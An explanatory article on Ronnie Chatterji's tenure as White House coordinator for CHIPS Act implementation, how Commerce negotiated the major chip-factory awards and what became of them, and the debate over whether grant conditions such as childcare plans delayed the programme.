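# Ronnie Chatterji and the White House Coordination of the CHIPS Act

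## What was the White House CHIPS coordinator, and what did Ronnie Chatterji do in the post?

Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji is an American economist who served as White House Coordinator for CHIPS Implementation from September 2022 to August 2023. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the United States subsidises factories that make semiconductor chips. Several departments had funding or duties under the law, and the coordinator's job was to keep them working to one plan. The post was part of the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates economic policy among departments for the president. Chatterji did not award subsidies himself, as the Commerce Department ran the factory programme, and it chose the companies and signed the contracts after he had left.

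### Why Congress acted, and where the money went

Chips run cars, phones, missiles and the data centres behind AI. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service paper by Sargent and Sutter (2023), describes how the United States once led the world in making them, before production concentrated in East Asia. The US share of world chip-making capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022. Michael Schmidt, the first director of the factory programme, says the US share fell to zero for leading-edge chips, the most advanced in production, in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, an interview with three of the programme's former officials.

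Shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic made this slow decline an urgent problem. Car factories slowed or shut for lack of chips, as Service to America Medals' *Mike Schmidt* recounts, and car prices rose. In *How Industrial Policy Gets Done* (Tucker, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), a conversation among former officials, Chatterji says cars accounted for about a third of core consumer price inflation.

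President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022, after members of both parties had voted for it. According to BusinessWorld's *US picks team to oversee $52.7 billion in funding*, Congress approved $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research, plus a 25% tax credit, worth an estimated $24 billion, for investment in chip plants. About $50 billion of the direct funding went to the Commerce Department: $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Defense and State Departments and the National Science Foundation also received funding, and the Treasury had to write the rules for the tax credit.

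Commerce set up the CHIPS Program Office to manage the $39 billion and gave it $780 million for administration. The office was inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Congress reserved $2 billion for older types of chip but otherwise left the office free to design the program, which Schmidt called "basically a blank slate" in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026). Other departments had views on what the design should be.

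### What Executive Order 14080 set up

Biden signed Executive Order 14080 on 25 August 2022, sixteen days after the act. Its purpose, in the words of the White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Implement the CHIPS and Science Act* (2022), was "to implement the semiconductor funding". The White House text directs every executive agency except the independent regulators to give priority, as far as the law allows, to six aims:

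- protecting taxpayers' money, with strong compliance and accountability measures for recipients
- meeting economic, sustainability and national security needs, by building domestic capacity in both leading-edge and mature chips
- securing long-term US leadership in microelectronics, including through a research network
- drawing in large-scale private investment, partly by reducing its risk
- spreading the benefits, through well-paid union jobs, investment in disadvantaged communities and openings for start-ups, small firms and businesses owned by women, veterans and members of minorities
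- strengthening regional clusters of manufacturers, suppliers, researchers and trained workers.

The order does not rank them, so it gives officials no rule for choosing between a fab (a chip factory) of great military value and one that would bring union jobs to a poor county.

The order also created the CHIPS Implementation Steering Council, a group of senior officials, to "coordinate policy development" under the act. Its three co-chairs were the president's assistant for economic policy, who directs the NEC; the national security adviser; and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The other members included the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense, Commerce, Labor and Energy, and the heads of the budget office, the Small Business Administration, the intelligence community and the National Science Foundation. The president's domestic policy assistant,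 chief economist and cyber director were also members, and the co-chairs could invite more agencies.

Under a clause near the end, nothing in the order shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to a department or its head. Such wording is routine in executive orders, but here it left the Commerce Department in control of the money. NIST's *Supporting Statement* on the programme explains that a company seeking a subsidy had to apply to the Secretary of Commerce. The CHIPS Program Office administered the programme. The council could discuss the programme's purpose, but it had no vote on whether a company such as Intel got a grant.

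The order also does not mention a coordinator. The White House announced that post on 20 September 2022, putting Chatterji in charge of managing the council's work and ensuring "effective interagency coordination". It also named five people at Commerce, including Schmidt as director of the CHIPS Program Office and Todd Fisher, a former private-equity executive, as an adviser there.

The coordinator's influence came from the people above him. Schmidt told Statecraft that the coordinator operated at "deputies level", just below the heads of departments, and reported to the White House chief of staff, the NEC, the National Security Council and the science office. He could call departments together, press them for answers and take disputes to his superiors, but he could not sign or block an award.

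### Chatterji's route to the post

Chatterji studied economics at Cornell, earned his doctorate at Berkeley's business school and worked as a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs. He has been on the faculty of Duke University since 2006. He joined President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers when Christina Romer, one of his former professors, chaired it. Much of his work there was on credit for small businesses after the financial crisis. In 2020 he won the Democratic primary for North Carolina state treasurer but lost the general election, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua professor Ronnie Chatterji appointed to White House position overseeing semiconductor bill*.

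In April 2021 he became chief economist of the Commerce Department under Secretary Gina Raimondo, and his work came to be mostly about shortages. He described it in Statecraft's *How to Allocate $52 Billion in CHIPS Funding*, an interview he gave some months after leaving government. Raimondo would ask why lumber cost so much, and his staff would pick a price index, consult the government's statisticians and call people in the industry. One inquiry began with home builders and led to oriented strand board, a wood panel they use in large quantities, then to the resin that binds the board, and finally to petrochemical plants whose pipes had frozen in a winter storm.

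Chips mattered most, because a shortage of them meant a shortage of cars. Chatterji's office helped bring chief executives together to look for remedies, and he concluded that the government could do little about supply in the short term but more over a decade. He saw the CHIPS Act as the long-term answer. Asia Business Daily's *Roni Chatterjee, Key Architect of US 'Semiconductor Act,' Leaving the White House* calls him the leading figure in the act's passage. He describes himself more modestly, and probably more accurately, as one of a small group at Commerce who thought a lot about chips, as well as about lumber, steel, aluminium and transformers.

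Each of Biden's large spending laws had a coordinator. Gene Sperling coordinated the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law; Mitch Landrieu, the infrastructure law; and John Podesta, the Inflation Reduction Act, with its clean-energy subsidies. As Chatterji understands it, the practice came from Biden's experience as vice president, when he oversaw the $787 billion stimulus of Obama's first term and concluded that one identifiable person should answer for how a law is carried out. Chatterji already knew the Commerce Department and the White House economic staff, and he moved to the NEC as the CHIPS Act was passing.

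### How he spent his time

Chatterji estimated that he spent about half his week on the agencies that held CHIPS money. He spoke to them several times a week, individually or as a group, about the programmes they were setting up, their hiring and the state of the funds. The aim was to make sure that "one side knows what the other side is doing".

Chatterji spent another quarter of his time keeping the White House informed. He briefed the NEC's director, first Brian Deese and later Lael Brainard, and attended a daily meeting where colleagues told him how the chip programme affected the Inflation Reduction Act and the president's supply-chain work. He worked with the press office before events and with the staff who handle state and local governments. If an agency had a question about science policy, he knew whom to ask. Economists in government usually write a memo and leave the decision to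 someone else, and Chatterji, a professor, said it took him a long time to move from that to management.

The remaining quarter of his work was explaining the spending to the public. Congress had voted $52 billion for one industry that most people already thought profitable, and many of Chatterji's fellow economists had been taught that such subsidies always fail. He made the case for the subsidies to economists, the press, and state and local leaders whose governments were offering their own incentives for chip plants.

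This division of time is a rough recollection, but it fits descriptions from his time in office. In November 2022 he told the Duke Chronicle that his main duty was "consistency and synergy" between the CHIPS Act and the administration's other big laws. Tucker and colleagues record a slightly more political account of the job, in which he was the "quarterback" and what mattered most was whether the programme reflected Biden's priorities.

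The White House account of the Steering Council's first meeting, on 6 October 2022, lists seventeen participants. All three co-chairs came, as did Raimondo, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and the director of national intelligence. State and Defense sent their deputy secretaries, and Labor sent the director of its Good Jobs Initiative. Chatterji explained how the work would proceed and how the White House would coordinate it. Then the agencies presented their plans. Raimondo covered the manufacturing and research money, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks the supply of chips for weapons, Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman diplomacy with allies, and the head of the National Science Foundation worker training. The account records discussion and briefings but no decisions, as one might expect, since the council had little power beyond coordination.

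Chatterji's work on allies was less formal. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union were offering their own chip subsidies or had plants that Washington hoped to attract, and officials at State and Commerce were already talking to those governments. When a foreign counterpart asked how the CHIPS Act was going, the American official would send Chatterji a note, and he would brief them, sometimes in writing but more often orally. He also contacted these officials when a company told him something they ought to know about a country. These exchanges became more frequent before summits, such as those of the Pacific economic forum APEC, and before meetings of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council.

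He most wanted those officials to understand the danger of a bidding war, which he explains to students by auctioning a jar of pennies. Nobody knows how many coins are in the jar, and the professor always makes money because the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated most. Economists call this the winner's curse. A government that outbids another for a chip plant may overpay in the same way, and it may have paid for nothing if the company would have chosen that site anyway. With a fixed $39 billion, overpaying for one fab also means funding fewer fabs. The briefings told allies what Washington planned to support so that the governments could avoid driving up the price for one another. Chatterji also did not want every part of the industry in the United States. He saw no sense in building a rival to ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

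It is unclear whether the briefings changed what any ally offered. Chatterji describes how information moved but gives no example of another government reducing a subsidy as a result.

### A case of coordination: the funding notice

The best-documented coordination from Chatterji's time was on the Notice of Funding Opportunity, which told companies how to apply for factory subsidies and how Commerce would judge their applications. On Schmidt's first day, in September 2022, Raimondo announced from the White House podium that the notice would be out in six months. The team writing it had five permanent employees and up to thirty people on loan from elsewhere in Commerce.

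The notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), came out on 28 February 2023, within the deadline. It let companies submit statements of interest from that day, and Chatterji gives the same date. Dates from earlier in the month may come from a companion paper on Commerce's goals for the industry, *Vision for Success*. The reading list in Tucker and colleagues dates that paper to 13 February.

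As a rule of thumb, Schmidt divided the six months into three for writing the notice and three for "interagency negotiation". Commerce sent its draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the president's budget office that reviews agencies' drafts before release. The draft then went to every agency that might have an interest and to every White House office that deals with those agencies. Comments on a single subject, such as cybersecurity or the environment, might come from several places and contradict one another, and the CHIPS Program Office had to answer all of them.

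Some were easy to answer. NASA wanted the notice to say that the programme would fund semiconductor investments in space as well as on Earth. Commerce replied that the statute required the investment to be in America, and therefore on Earth.

A more serious dispute concerned reporting. Reviewers pressed Commerce to specify in the notice what information recipients would have to send the government, as funding notices normally do. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which controls how federal agencies collect information from the public, would also have required Commerce to publish its reporting requirements within weeks. Schmidt refused because the requirements would involve companies' commercial secrets and he expected to have to negotiate them deal by deal. Sara Myers, the programme's chief of staff, said it eventually took two years to settle what companies should report. If Commerce had given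 way in early 2023, it would have set those rules before it had any applications to test them on.

Schmidt, Fisher and Myers remember the comments they refused better than the ones they accepted. Schmidt said, "The way to move quickly is to accept comments", though an office that accepts them all loses focus. Fisher explained why the office could accept some. Most federal grant programmes score applications by points, so each added requirement shifts the result. The CHIPS notice had no points. It listed six areas of evaluation, which ExecutiveGov (2023) gives as economic and national security, commercial viability, financial strength, technical feasibility and readiness, workforce development, and broader impacts. Applicants had to reach a minimum in each, and security counted most. Beyond that, officials could use their judgement. Asking applicants for one more plan, including the childcare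 plan that later drew so much criticism, therefore took away little of the office's freedom to decide. By giving security the most weight, Commerce also supplied the ranking of aims that Biden's order left out.

The three months were partly Commerce's own choice, since, as Myers pointed out, the office did not have to issue this kind of notice. Issuing one gave the programme a structure and protected it from the complaint that Commerce was acting alone, but it also required a full round of review.

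Schmidt called the White House arrangement "hugely helpful" because it gave him one point of contact, though nobody can say how long the review would have taken without a coordinator. His opinion counts for something because he had to get the draft through. But he did not credit Chatterji with settling any particular dispute, and the refusals he and Myers described came from Commerce. Chatterji says "we" when he talks about the design of the notice and of the preliminary terms that Commerce later signed with companies, so his own share of the work is hard to measure.

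### Departure, and who coordinates chip policy now

Chatterji left the White House on 4 August 2023 and went back to Duke. Asia Business Daily, citing Politico, quotes Brainard on Chatterji's mix of economic and management skills and reports that Raimondo called him an "incredibly valuable asset". In his parting interview, he again discussed bidding wars between American states and between countries, and said he had tried to stress the issue to all his colleagues. His brief farewell message, which Greater Kashmir's *Indian American White House adviser on microchips steps down* reproduces, thanked colleagues at the White House and Commerce.

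Chatterji left the post before Commerce had made any award. Companies had taken longer to apply than the CHIPS Program Office expected. Intel's last application arrived in September 2023, and Schmidt dates the start of active evaluation and negotiation to late summer or autumn. Commerce reached its first preliminary terms, with the defence contractor BAE Systems, after that. Chatterji therefore helped shape the rules Commerce used to choose recipients, but as coordinator he had no part in the choices.

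Ryan Harper succeeded Chatterji and held the post during the bargaining. Schmidt describes Harper at work only once, when he helped arrange an evening at the White House bowling alley for both sides after weeks of contract talks with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had worn them out.

The legal standing of Order 14080 is now uncertain. President Trump began revoking Biden's orders in January 2025, with a list described in the Federal Register (2025) as "the first of many steps". The US Code still carries Order 14080 in full, and a June 2026 copy, Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 4651*, marks no revocation. But on 28 November 2025 Trump announced that he was cancelling everything Biden had not "directly signed", as Akan (2025) reported in *Trump Says He Is Canceling All Biden Executive Orders Signed With Autopen*. Trump's stated reason was that aides had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces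 a signature. It is unclear whether the announcement covers Order 14080, and so whether the Steering Council still exists even formally.

In practice the work has moved to Commerce. An order of 31 March 2025 placed the CHIPS Program Office inside the new United States Investment Accelerator, which helps companies with investments of more than $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *White House Wraps CHIPS Office Into New US Investment Accelerator*. The White House also told the Accelerator to negotiate "much better" deals than Biden's officials had, as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *The old CHIPS Act is dead. Meet the new CHIPS deal*. In July 2025 Commerce appointed Bill Frauenhofer to direct the office, MeriTalk reported. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was taking back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that Biden's officials had chosen to run a national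 chip research centre, according to Zhang (2025) in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*. The factory programme was still open in August 2026, when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed a 1 November deadline for companies to submit concept plans.

It is not clear whether anyone at the NEC still does Chatterji's old job. In early 2026, Fisher thought the problem it was meant to address remained. He told ChinaTalk that even the CHIPS team had to deal with the Treasury over tax credits and a separate part of Commerce over export controls, and that questions about demand for chips also involved the Defense and Energy Departments. He pointed to Japan, which combines more of these functions in one organization, and asked how the White House might build something that "integrates all of this".

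## How were the awards to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron decided, and what has become of them?

Commerce negotiated all four awards after Chatterji left the NEC in August 2023. Intel, TSMC, Samsung and the American memory-chip maker Micron signed preliminary terms in March and April 2024, and Commerce announced their final awards between 15 November and 20 December that year. The procedure and some of the reasoning about how much to pay dated from Chatterji's time.

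### From application to payment

A company first sent the CHIPS Program Office a statement of interest. The office received 692, according to *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs*, a status report by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The company could then submit a pre-application to learn what its chances were, or go straight to a full application. Officials reviewed the full application against the six areas in the funding notice. An Investment Committee, which included financiers and semiconductor engineers, approved that review and worked out the size of the award.

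If the project passed, Commerce drew up non-binding preliminary terms, which stated the amount and whether it would come as a grant or a loan. Officials then carried out due diligence, checking the facts on which the project's success depended and deciding how far they could reduce its risks. After that, the two sides negotiated a final award. Under the award, the company spends its own money first, and Commerce reimburses part of it at each agreed milestone. The last milestone in the programme falls in October 2033.

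Chatterji told Statecraft that if a project stalls, the government withholds the next instalment and can, in some circumstances, claw back money it has already paid. He was less keen on clawback because punishing a company does not necessarily get a factory built.

He also explained why the team separated preliminary terms from the final award. Commerce had to decide who should get the money and with what safeguards, and he thought it unworkable to settle both in a single announcement. The team borrowed the two-stage approach from private deal-making. An early announcement let officials show the public some progress, hear objections and give other applicants an idea of what a deal might look like. But announcing too soon could commit the government to a bad deal. Chatterji called the arrangement a compromise between those risks.

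The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists nineteen companies with final awards, the last of them announced on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. Another twelve had only preliminary terms, and as of June 2026 there was no public record of a final award to any of them. They include Microchip Technology, which in January 2024 became the second company in the programme to reach preliminary terms.

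### How much to pay

Commerce's guideline was for direct funding to cover 5 to 15% of a project's capital cost. Chatterji said the range came from looking at what governments around the world were offering. A 10% award for a $10 billion fab would be $1 billion. The company could also receive state and local incentives and the federal investment tax credit, worth up to another $2.5 billion at its original 25% rate.

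The Investment Committee estimated each project's rate of return to decide how much to award it. Companies generally have a "hurdle rate", the lowest return at which they will invest, and American fabs have trouble reaching it. Dan Kim, the programme's chief economist, explained why in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*. About 60 to 70% of a new fab is equipment that is the same everywhere, but in the United States installing it costs more, labour is more expensive and construction takes longer.

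To take a simplified example of the test, suppose a company wants a 12% return, and a $10 billion American fab would earn it $1.1 billion a year, or 11%. If the government paid about $830 million of the cost, the company would earn the same $1.1 billion on about $9.17 billion of its own money, which is 12%. Any subsidy beyond that would be more than the company needed to reach its target. In practice the calculation depends on forecasts of costs and chip prices over many years, and much of the information comes from the applicant. Schmidt told Statecraft that the method was "as much art as science". The committee spent hours applying it even to the first small deals, and some staff wondered how they would get through the big ones.

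The test also assumes that the company would not build without help. Chatterji said that paying for a project that would have gone ahead anyway "would defeat the purpose", and that officials could not know for certain at the time which projects would. Some plans made before the CHIPS Act became law may still have depended on it. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that chipmakers began hiring in expectation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, five months after that vote and nine months before the CHIPS Act became law.

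When a company was already building one fab, Schmidt said, Commerce's CHIPS office would fund a little of it and use the money as leverage to get a second and third. It wanted three fabs from TSMC. Fisher, who ran the investment side, told ChinaTalk that because of the way TSMC builds, a third fab made a fourth almost certain, and the company would then go on to six. He saw no reason to pay for fabs that TSMC would build anyway.

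Applicants also had to show that they had customers. Kim said Commerce would not fund a fab with no hope of getting customers, and his colleagues called buyers to ask about their plans. Some buyers were more willing to commit once they knew the government was prepared to back the supplier.

### The jar of pennies

The winner's curse in Chatterji's penny auction also applies to chip subsidies. Suppose a fab would bring $1 billion in benefits to whichever country gets it. Three governments that don't know this figure estimate the benefits at $700 million, $1 billion and $1.4 billion. If each offers a subsidy equal to its estimate, the third wins the fab but loses $400 million, even though the three estimates were about right on average.

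Chatterji had a further objection to such contests: the winner may never recover the money through jobs and taxes.

The analogy is imperfect because, unlike a penny, a fab is worth more to some governments than to others. A government that fears losing its supply of chips from Taiwan has good reason to pay more, but it still should not pay more than it takes to change the company's mind. The rate-of-return test helped by tying the offer to the project's costs, but it could not eliminate foreign competition altogether. TSMC could build more fabs in Taiwan, and Micron already had plants in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, so an American project had to look attractive compared with those alternatives.

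### What the companies asked for and what they got

The leading-edge companies together asked for between $70 billion and $75 billion, nearly twice the programme's entire budget. They got about $25 billion. Commerce sent its first offers around Thanksgiving 2023, and the following Monday Fisher flew to California to discuss Intel's offer with its chief executive. Agreeing on preliminary terms took nearly four more months. The office was bargaining with all the companies at once, since money promised to one was unavailable to the others. The schedule of payments was as contentious as the totals.

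The money available for other awards also shrank in 2024, when Congress reserved up to $3.5 billion of the $39 billion for Secure Enclave, a project to make advanced chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Commerce OIG reports that the CHIPS Program Office then dropped a planned competition for research facilities.

Commerce did well to bargain the requests down by two-thirds, but it may still have paid more than it needed to. Companies have every reason to start with a high request, and only they knew what they would have accepted.

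| Company | Preliminary terms | Final award | Direct funding | Loans | Planned US investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 20 March 2024 | 26 November 2024 | $7.865 billion | None | About $90 billion |
| TSMC | 8 April 2024 | 15 November 2024 | $6.565 billion | $5 billion | $65 billion, later $165 billion |
| Samsung | 15 April 2024 | 20 December 2024 | $4.745 billion | None | $37 billion |
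| Micron | 25 April 2024 | 10 December 2024 | $6.165 billion, later $6.44 billion | None | About $125 billion, later about $200 billion |

The investment figures are the companies' own plans and cover different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison. The funding figures are maximums.

Some accounts put TSMC's award at $11.565 billion, which includes $5 billion in loans. The direct funding of about $6.6 billion was 10% of its original $65 billion plan, in the middle of Commerce's range. In March 2025 TSMC raised the plan to $165 billion, which lowered that share to 4% without changing the amount of funding.

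### Is 4% enough?

The Trump administration came to treat that second percentage as a standard for federal support. In March 2025 Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act and said tariffs would do more to bring factories to the United States. He complained that companies "don't spend" the money, although the programme reimburses them for money they have already spent. In June, after the programme had moved under the Investment Accelerator, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that "4% or less" of a project's value seemed a more appropriate federal share.

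Few awards met that standard. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that direct funding covered 5% or less of the expected cost of only two of forty projects. Samsung's share was 12.8%. But by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cut or cancelled. TSMC and Micron brought their shares below 4% by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million in June 2025 as part of its revised deal.

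Lutnick's supporters can fairly ask why TSMC needed 10% for its first three fabs if it would build the rest without another grant. Fisher called the idea that Biden's officials should have held out for more fabs "a total red herring". He argued that demand had changed because of AI, and that the industry would reach a trillion dollars in annual sales in 2026, when it had expected to do so by 2030. His explanation is plausible and fits his earlier bet that three fabs would lead to more, but we can't know whether TSMC would have taken less.

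The percentage is a poor measure of value. It falls whenever a company announces a bigger plan, even if the plan is vague or decades long, and it leaves out the tax credit. In July 2025, a month after Lutnick's testimony, Trump signed a law that raised the credit from 25% to 35%. On qualifying spending, that increase costs the government more than it would save by cutting a grant from 10% to 4%.

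### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

Intel was in a weaker position than the others. Its share price fell sharply after it published poor results in August 2024, and its board later pushed out the chief executive. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to convert Intel's federal funding into a 9.9% stake in the company. The government would pay $5.7 billion from the factory award "as promptly as practicable" and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a total of $8.9 billion. That price valued Intel at about $90 billion. The deal would make the government Intel's largest shareholder and released the company from the milestones in its factory award.

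One argument for the exchange is that taxpayers get an asset for money that Commerce had already promised to give away. Intel also got cash when it needed it. Under the old contract it had to build before it was paid, and it had just postponed its Ohio fab to 2030. The agreement discourages Intel from selling its factories, as its chief financial officer pointed out. If Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%, the government may buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. Some analysts thought that Intel could become a "national champion" in advanced chips.

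Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service warned of "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". The Commerce Department now has a stake in Intel and contracts with its competitors, TSMC and Samsung. Biden's officials had been wary of mixing the government's roles. Schmidt told ChinaTalk that they once considered using a company's business with the export-control office as leverage over its award, until Commerce's general counsel said, "We don't do that." Schmidt later wondered whether they had been too precious about it. The exchange that gave the department its Intel stake may also be legally insecure, since Intel told investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might void it.

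Dropping the milestones is harder to defend. Congress set up the programme to get fabs built, and Commerce's main way of making sure this happened was to withhold money. As a shareholder, the government profits if Intel's shares rise, whether or not the Ohio fab opens. The administration could have taken shares and kept at least some of the milestones.

The government has not demanded equity from every recipient. GlobalFoundries, another recipient, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in the company. But in January 2026, Commerce proposed to give USA Rare Earth $277 million in direct funding and up to $1.3 billion in loans in return for equity.

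### The factories

TSMC has made the most progress. Its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, is producing leading-edge chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. Schmidt says no company had made leading-edge chips in the United States for a decade. In December 2025 the press reported that TSMC had brought forward mass production at its second Phoenix fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited demand for AI.

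Samsung's award includes $4.3 billion for two fabs and a research laboratory in Taylor. Samsung postponed full-scale production there from 2024 to 2025 before it reached preliminary terms for the award. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 account does not record that production has begun.

Micron started building in Clay, New York, in January 2026. Its award provides $4.6 billion for two memory fabs there and $1.5 billion for a fab in Boise, Idaho. The company has delayed the opening of the first New York fab from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030.

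Intel's fab in New Albany, Ohio, has slipped from 2026 to 2030. In July 2025 the company said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers, though it was still building in June 2026. Only $1.5 billion of the original award was for Ohio. The largest part, $3.94 billion, was for building two fabs and modernising a third in Chandler, Arizona, and $1.86 billion was for modernising a plant in Hillsboro, Oregon.

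### The tax credit's deadline

For future fabs, the tax credit matters more than what is left of the grants. Fisher put the combined cost of the credit and the grants at about $100 billion. Since the grants come to at most $39 billion, the credit would account for about $60 billion, far more than the $24 billion estimated in 2022. But the credit excludes property on which construction begins after 31 December 2026, though fabs already under construction by then can still qualify.

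In August 2026 the Senate Finance Committee's Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, promised to work to extend the advanced manufacturing investment credit, according to the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. Other members of Congress want to widen the credit. One proposal would cover the materials that go into chips, and another would make clear that the credit applies to chip-making in space, according to Thomson Reuters' *bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion*.

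Michel (2026) argues in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that Congress should let the tax credit expire because this is the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres and the growth of AI. The AI boom does weaken the case for subsidies meant only to get more fabs built somewhere in the world. Schmidt accepts that AI made a worldwide expansion inevitable, but says the subsidies influenced how much of it happened in the United States. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States and the credit makes it affordable.

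On 19 November 2026 Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states have the Samsung and TSMC plants, introduced a bill to extend the credit for five years. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported on 27 November, in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, that the bill had gone to the Finance Committee but had not passed.

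## Did the conditions attached to the money delay the programme?

Commerce signed its first preliminary terms 16 months after the CHIPS Act became law and announced its first final award after 25 months. Critics blamed the conditions that Biden's officials had attached to the money, especially the childcare requirement. Some conditions did cause delays, but the most troublesome were older federal rules and security requirements, and bargaining over money and risk took longer than any of them.

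### The "everything bagel"

The best-known criticism came from a liberal, Klein (2023), whose New York Times column *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* argued that governments often add so many worthy aims to a project that they fail at the main one. His first example was housing for homeless people in San Francisco. One building took three years and cost less than $400,000 a flat, while similar projects often took at least six years and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a flat. Its developers used private money, which freed them from the rules that come with public funds. They estimated that rules like the city's preference for small contractors could add six to nine months.

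Klein feared the same for chips. The industry estimated that building and running a fab for ten years already cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and the funding notice added requirements for companies and removed none. The economist Adam Ozimek told him that a highway that goes over budget still gets built, but an industry that has to compete worldwide can fail. Klein worried about the combined effect of the requirements. He did not think a childcare plan by itself would make the programme fail, since companies building such expensive factories could manage one.

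Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Klein that the conditions were "nudges" that would help the projects succeed. A new fab would need 7,000 to 9,000 workers, and almost nobody in the building trades was unemployed, so companies would have to recruit women and think about childcare. This is a good defence of the childcare and training plans, but a weaker one of asking companies to split supply contracts into smaller lots so that small and minority-owned firms could bid. Splitting contracts does little to staff a fab and may raise its cost.

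Conservatives went further. Bourne (2023) wrote in *National Conservatives Can't Wish Away Political Realities* that the funding was "buckling under" childcare mandates and equity strategies, though Commerce had published its funding notice only seven weeks earlier. Senator Tommy Tuberville later said such policies had slowed the programme "to a near halt". Two investment executives wrote an article headlined "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] killed the CHIPS Act".

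American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours industrial policy, reviewed these claims in August 2024 and found them overstated, because Commerce had by then committed most of the $39 billion. Its own objection was that if Republicans come to see such a programme as partisan, they may not vote for the next one, whether or not the conditions caused any delay.

### What companies had to do

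Only applicants for more than $150 million had to submit a plan for giving fab and construction workers access to childcare, as Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen explain in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (2025). Other conditions ranged from legal requirements to suggestions.

| Subject | What applied |
|---|---|
| Construction wages | The law required companies to pay the local prevailing wage |
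| Share buybacks | The law barred companies from using CHIPS money for them |
| China | Recipients could not make certain transactions there for ten years |
| State and local support | Applicants had to show that they had it |
| Profits | Recipients of more than $150 million had to share unexpectedly high returns with the government |
| Workforce | The law required a plan |
| Childcare | Commerce required a plan from applicants for more than $150 million |
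| Equity and climate | Commerce asked for plans |
| Agreements with building unions | Commerce "strongly" encouraged them |

Commerce usually did not dictate the contents of the plans it asked for. The notice did not use a points system, so officials could accept a weak plan if a project mattered enough to national security. Fisher told Statecraft that officials could also choose which promises to write into the final contract.

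Buybacks caused more argument inside the government. A company that buys back its own shares returns cash to investors, and some on the left wanted to stop recipients from doing so, even with their own money. Fisher disagreed because Commerce was paying only a small part of each project's cost, and the companies had to raise the rest from investors who expected a return. Chatterji said officials had discussed buybacks at length while designing the programme. When Commerce offered BAE Systems $35 million, his interviewer pointed out that the company had recently agreed to buy back almost $2 billion of its shares. Chatterji expected Commerce and the company to settle the matter in the final contract.

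### Chatterji's reply, and the test he proposed

Chatterji told Statecraft in late 2023 that the conditions had not been big sticking points. Companies had sent more than 500 statements of interest and 130 applications, and many already met the childcare requirement in some way.

Those numbers show that companies wanted the money, but the conditions could still have caused delays. A company hoping for $1 billion will still apply even if it has to spend two months writing a childcare plan. The figure of 130 also seems to include pre-applications, because Commerce had received only 92 full applications by the June 2024 deadline. Some companies may have dropped out because of the conditions, but Erten and colleagues identify only one condition as an obstacle for some applicants, the need for state and local support.

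Chatterji also proposed a better test, waiting until the money had gone out to see whether projects stalled because companies were struggling to comply. If they did, officials should ask whether the condition was essential or whether its burdens outweighed its benefits. He predicted that childcare would not be the problem.

So far Chatterji appears to be right about childcare. In its July 2026 review of postponed fabs, the Congressional Research Service lists late federal money, labour shortages, weak demand and environmental review as causes. It does not list childcare or equity plans. But his test covers only the period after the money is paid out, so it misses any time companies and officials spent on conditions before an award.

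### What took up the negotiations

The fullest account of the period before the awards comes from the officials who negotiated them. Schmidt told Statecraft that he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, probably 30 minutes of it on childcare. Micron was already building a large childcare centre in Boise because it needed one to attract staff.

Fisher said that, before a preliminary agreement, the two sides spent by far the most time on the commercial terms, including the amount, the milestones and how much money would come early. The next biggest cause of delay was the contract itself. Officials had expected to spend the last stage on matters such as workforce and environmental commitments while lawyers handled the rest, but companies objected to the basic legal terms. They wanted to know when the government could stop paying, demand money back or end the agreement, and who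 would be running the office in ten years. Federal contracts normally give the government wide discretion, which companies used to dealing with Singapore or Japan did not expect. When Schmidt asked TSMC's main lawyer how the American contract compared with Japan's, the lawyer said that TSMC had no contract with Japan, which paid after the company submitted evidence of its investment.

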